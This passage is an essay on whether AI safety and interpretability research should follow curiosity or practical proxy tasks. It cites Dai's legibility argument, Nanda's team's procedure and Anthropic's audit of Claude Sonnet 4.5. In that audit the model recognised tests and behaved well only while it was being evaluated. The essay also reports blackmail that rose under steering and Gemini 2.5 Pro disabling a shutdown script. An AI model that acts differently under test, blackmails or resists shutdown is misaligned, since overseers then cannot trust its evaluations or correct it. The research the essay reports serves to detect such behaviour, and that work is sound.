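Ngo answered with a different history of the field. In the first decades of AI, he said, researchers were trying to understand cognition. They set that aside for gains that were easier to measure with the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which is the method behind today's leading systems. On this account, people built dangerous AI by giving up curiosity. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight, and suggested a way to test his. If he was right, one significant reason researchers stayed away from deep learning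 should have been that they thought it didn't explain cognition. He suspected that this was so but hadn't looked it up.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* contains a similar history, in which early researchers tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition and most of their successors no longer have that ambition. A commenter there found it strange to think AI became less scientific once there was real machine intelligence to study, and said that building large networks and understanding minds are related.

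Ngo's history, even if right, is only a partial answer to Dai's question. It may explain what drove progress once companies and laboratories had a method that improved with scale, but somebody had to discover that method first, perhaps out of curiosity. Curious people can make a discovery that others then exploit for money or power, and the discoverers have little say in what follows.

### Illegible problems

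Dai's other objection was that curious safety researchers can do harm even if they never make AI more capable. He had explained why a month earlier, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025). He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. Illegible problems are ones they would probably overlook. He argued that solving a legible problem removes a reason for delay and so leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

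Suppose a company will release a powerful system once researchers solve one legible problem, which will take five years. Meanwhile, a few people work on an illegible problem and have a 10% chance of solving it each year. The chance that they finish before the release is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If new recruits help solve the legible problem in three years, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Although the recruits' work was useful, it made the company more likely to release a system with a dangerous flaw. If the recruits had instead made the illegible problem legible, the company would have waited for a solution to that too, which is why Dai considered making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

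The argument depends on leaders waiting. One reader doubted they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. If the company in the example releases its system after four years whatever happens, the chance of solving the illegible problem in time is 34% with or without the recruits, so their work on the legible problem is a gain with no downside.

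Dai also recorded a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Solving a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, may give researchers the knowledge they need for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. Dai responded by asking whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The reader who brought up the xAI contract also suspected that many illegible problems attract little attention because they aren't very important. Dai's list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. The argument about legibility can't settle whether these problems deserve priority over flaws in current models, because that depends on how one expects AI to develop.

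Nothing in the mechanism makes curious researchers more likely than practical ones to choose legible problems. Dai noted that researchers and funders also tend to overlook the illegible ones. A person who selects projects by measurable usefulness will have trouble justifying work on something that few people understand, while a curious person may take it up because it is puzzling. Dai's argument does show that neither an interesting question nor a useful-looking result guarantees a good effect.

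### Whether explicit strategy does better

Dai proposed reasoning explicitly about consequences instead of following curiosity. He thought the world was too complicated and changeable for people to rely on intuitive motives, which didn't have enough "compute" behind them to keep producing good strategies.

Dai's own account of the illegible problems is evidence against this. He wrote that the considerations had probably been guiding his choice of problems intuitively before he reasoned about them explicitly, which he first did on the day he wrote the post. An unexplained bad feeling about a philosopher's decision to join Anthropic prompted him to work them out. He needed explicit reasoning to turn his intuition into an argument that other people could examine.

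Ngo said that good strategy needs deep curiosity about what strategy is and how it works, and asked for examples of consequentialist reasoning that had gone well. Dai found this hard because he thought humans were very bad at such reasoning. His examples included the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy. Ngo accepted economics as the most solid case but was unsure whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely. He added that if people reason so badly about consequences, they should look for strategies that require less of that reasoning.

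That is a fair reply, but ignoring the consequences doesn't make them less important. Dai suggested that virtues had worked better when the world changed slowly and people could learn from their mistakes, whereas with AI they may have to find a good strategy on the first try. This argument is strongest for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a method that also makes AI more capable. It is much weaker when a researcher is choosing an experiment for the next few weeks, since a bad choice will usually waste only that time.

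## How to run and judge a curiosity-driven project

A few wasted weeks are a small loss if the researcher then stops, but one interesting experiment leads to another, and a curious person can continue for most of a year without learning much that matters. Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which explains AI models' behaviour by studying their internal computations, has published a procedure meant to prevent this.

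Training produces those computations by adjusting billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, so its developers have a program that works but that they can't read. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations, look for patterns in them, and change them to see how the output changes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a classic description of the aim, which compares it to turning a compiled computer program back into readable source code. Nanda's team used to hope for a nearly complete explanation of this kind, but in December 2025 it announced that it had given up that goal and would choose problems by how much solving them would help advanced AI turn out well.

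### The procedure

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes two kinds of project. In a focused project, researchers start from a theory of change, pick an intermediate goal, and choose a proxy task (a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal they can't yet test). In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity from one step to the next and turn to a proxy task at the end.

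An explorer starts by choosing a setting that looks useful under several views of how AI will develop, such as models that reason at length before answering, or real cases of deceptive behaviour. The team advises against exploring in tiny models or models trained to misbehave, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. One commenter thought artificial models were often the better stand-in, since future systems may scheme against their testers and current ones mostly don't. The two sides eventually roughly agreed that artificial models are good for testing a specific expectation, while real ones are better for free exploration.

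The researcher then follows their curiosity for a period fixed in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and allows longer when experiments are slow. The researcher doesn't have to think about proxy tasks during this period, but every few days they review what the big idea is and which threads look promising. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task on which the insight makes a difference, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they drop the project or extend it once, again for a fixed time.

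The proxy task can be as simple as a correct prediction, but the prediction should involve more than interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher might find a component that seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested. The team would find this more convincing if *steering* the model (adding a fixed pattern to its activations or subtracting one) changed how often it resorted to blackmail.

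### An example from start to finish

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a tidied account of their project. They took texts written by a reasoning model and compared the probabilities that this model and its base model, the version before reasoning training, assigned to each next word.

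They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where two models agree exactly. Suppose the reasoning model gives the word "Wait" a 50% chance, and the models differ only in the probability they assign to it. If the base model gives it 45%, the divergence is 0.005. If the base model gives it 1%, the divergence is 1.6, about 300 times as large.

The large differences were rare. They came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the base model continue from "Wait", and it backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack and mostly lacked the ability to identify when to do it.

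To test the idea, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. At those points, they steered the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the training had mainly taught new skills, steering the base model to backtrack should have helped much less, so the test could have changed their minds. The performance the hybrid didn't recover may still reflect new skills.

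Building a hybrid became the proxy task only after the exploration had produced something to test, which the procedure allows.

### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence for proxy tasks comes from its own work in 2024. A single neuron in a network often responds to several apparently unrelated things, and many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of the first network's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern will represent one concept people can understand.

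The team compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the original activations and how few patterns they used. It found designs that scored better, but nobody knew what a better score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and a somewhat smaller error didn't show what the tool was good for. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

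The team made progress when it asked what autoencoders could do. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few of the patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team cut back its work on autoencoders and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without proxy tasks.

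This case is good evidence that a poor measure can waste months, whatever the motive of the people using it. The team took up autoencoders for an instrumental reason, to get a tool that would make much other work easier, and then spent months improving a score. That doesn't fit undisciplined curiosity very well, and a more curious group might have asked sooner what the patterns were.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

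In the other main case, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a partial remedy. As Nanda describes it, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the model became less aware of being tested, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The method used only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

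The 8% is not a direct measurement of how the model behaves with real users. The tests were contrived, and subtracting the pattern might have made the model behave worse for some reason other than reducing its awareness of tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* considers this unlikely but says researchers must check for it. Even so, the audit clearly showed that the 0% was unreliable, which was what Anthropic most needed to know.

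Nanda's team presents the audit as an example of focused work, in which the aim of evaluating future systems led to the goal of stopping them from behaving differently under test, and that goal led to a task on a current model. But Lindsey says the audit began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model turned out to blackmail more. So the best example in favour of proxy tasks started with curiosity, although in a setting where almost any discovery about the model would matter.

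Lindsey also thought it would have been a mistake to aim for more blackmail. Several patterns completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone, so his team had to explore further to understand what was happening. If they had searched for the pattern that produced the most misbehaviour, the final rate would have reflected their search as much as the model.

Another project by Nanda's team supports having a goal early. The team read training records from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested and apparent frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"). They found the work much less productive before they had a goal in mind. Especially for newcomers, they often recommend choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring it for a few days, then changing it if something better turns up.

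None of these projects had a comparison group of similar researchers working on the same problem from a different motive. The researchers in the Sonnet audit were curious, had an urgent practical problem, and could study a model that few others had seen, so we can't tell from the audit's success which of these mattered most.

### Exploring for longer

Lindsey's team allows more curiosity-driven work than Nanda's does. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's five members take an interesting question or behaviour and try things until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

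One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the direction in which the model's activations varied most seemed to track how strongly it was playing the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. A limit of two weeks plus one two-week extension might have ended this project before the discovery.

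Nanda's team accepts the example and thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to define proxy tasks at the start. It attributes the success to Lindsey's unusually good taste in research questions and his early access to new models, where there is a lot to find, and expects few readers to have either. The team is probably right about access. Taste is harder to justify as a reason for an exemption, because people absorbed in an unproductive project usually trust their own taste too.

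By the end of 2026, Lindsey's team had itself moved towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science. His reasons were that models increasingly think without putting their reasoning into words, and that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. These are reasons to work on different questions, but they don't settle how freely a researcher should explore a question once they have chosen it.

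Bau, who told the story of Galileo in reply to Nanda's proposal, called practical interpretability urgent and compared it to the work of Venetian glassmakers grinding lenses for spectacles. But he also wanted researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even with no practical reason, because AI gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. He told the reader who had objected to the Galileo story that he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". Another reader thought Galileo had been curious because he could at last hope for a definite answer.

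Galileo, who had a dispute to settle, nearly fits the procedure. Nanda's team says theories of change matter less to people whose goal is scientific understanding, but that these people should still validate their insights with objective tasks. The team's remaining disagreement with Bau is mostly about how many people should work on questions with no foreseeable use.

### Whether two weeks is too short

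If the greatest breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, as Ngo believes, a short time limit could prevent some of them. Nanda's team grants that "this might be true" and that some of the field should work this way, though its members disagree about how much. But they think the field already does too much of this work relative to its value because researchers enjoy it. They conclude that one more researcher should usually choose something practical. They admit they find it hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious kind of interpretability is.

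The disagreement depends on how much more valuable slow discoveries are than quick ones. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and 60% of the good ones show promise within two weeks, while the other good ones show nothing until week twelve. If we ignore the time needed to follow up a promising sign, a researcher who drops every direction that looks empty after two weeks can try twelve in 24 weeks and will find 12 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.72 good ones on average. A researcher who gives each direction twelve weeks can try only two and will find 0.2 on average. The patient researcher does better only if slow discoveries are more than 7.5 times as valuable as quick ones. People who believe in rare, enormous breakthroughs may well think they are, but nobody has measured this.

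Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wanted the field to stay creative and chaotic, and listed number theory and neural networks among subjects once dismissed as irrelevant. He also conceded, shortly before the Sonnet audit, that he had no example of interpretability making AI safer. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal of fully understanding networks and thought open-ended exploration was especially good at producing breakthroughs. But he agreed with Nanda's team that a field needs empirical feedback, and proposed measuring how well researchers' explanations can replace parts of a model without harming its performance. He wrote that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

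A 2026 paper supports the case for patience. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reported on many months of studying individual neurons and argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector in an image model that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. He never saw another such case, and he now thinks this one was ordinary generalisation. In early checks of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used an older model and weaker tools.

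Other work soon supported much of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. As testingthewaters noted, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's findings hold for those companies' private models.

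If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years building tools to undo superposition that was hardly there. The proxy tasks of 2024 had shown that autoencoders were often disappointing, but only a long study of the neurons themselves suggested why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had listed superposition among the obstacles to fully explaining networks, so the result also makes that goal look more attainable. But the original mistake was the one Yudkowsky had warned about, since curious people found a satisfying answer and didn't check it for long enough.

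Cammarata's months of work don't necessarily break the two-week rule, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains a strict and a lenient version of it. The main text allows only one extension without a proxy task. The appendix says readers can treat the limit as a check-in and carry on if they keep having ideas or see signs of progress. The lenient version would have allowed most long, fruitful projects, but also many fruitless ones, since people absorbed in an unproductive question rarely run out of ideas.

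yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, made a different criticism. Researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work, and then have to compete on some practical score with simpler methods that ignore the internals. The research that survives will be whatever did well on the score, even if it taught nobody anything about the model. Shone and Dunlap's practical tests show how this could happen. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. On that score alone a manager might end the work, although the neurons needed no labels and also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models.

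The best answer is to choose tasks that people can't do well without understanding something. Nanda's team already allows for this, since it counts predicting the effects of a change to the model as a proxy task. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes training AI assistants to make such predictions, in a way that lets people extract what the assistants have learned.

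### How to recognise a rabbit hole

A supervisor can judge a project by asking the researcher what the big idea is, especially if they ask every few days and compare the answers. They can't judge it by how absorbed the researcher is, since people get absorbed in bad projects as well as good ones. In a healthy project the answer changes and becomes more specific, as "what does reasoning training teach?" became "when to backtrack". In a rabbit hole the researcher tends to describe the next experiment instead. If the researcher reports a better score, the supervisor can ask what anyone could do with the improvement, a question sparse autoencoder researchers struggled to answer in early 2024.

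Another way to judge the project is to watch how the researcher reacts to a dull answer. Nanda's team noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to fancy methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team simply read the model's written reasoning and found that the behavior came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Someone who wants to know why a model resists shutdown should be glad to find out in an afternoon, and a researcher who is disappointed was probably more interested in the method.

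Proxy tasks chosen after the exploration deserve some suspicion, because a determined researcher can usually find one on which the insight seems to help. If a worthless insight has a 5% chance of seeming to help on any one task, it has a 64% chance of seeming to help on at least one of twenty independent tasks. A supervisor should ask how many tasks the researcher tried, and have the researcher predict the result on another model before anyone runs the test.

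How the researcher found the insight also matters. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, also supervised by Nanda's team, were studying why models make things up when they found patterns that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or place. Steering with these patterns made the model invent facts about unknown people, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many patterns could disrupt a model's answers in this way, but the team found these convincing because they came from a search that had nothing to do with refusing to answer.

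Sometimes a researcher wants to continue without a proxy task. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would allow this if the researcher can explain why a task should be hard to find and why the work is worth doing without one. A reply called this reasonable but a high bar. If several rounds of exploration produce nothing, Nanda's team advises switching to focused projects for a while, because the skills built there will make later explorations more productive.
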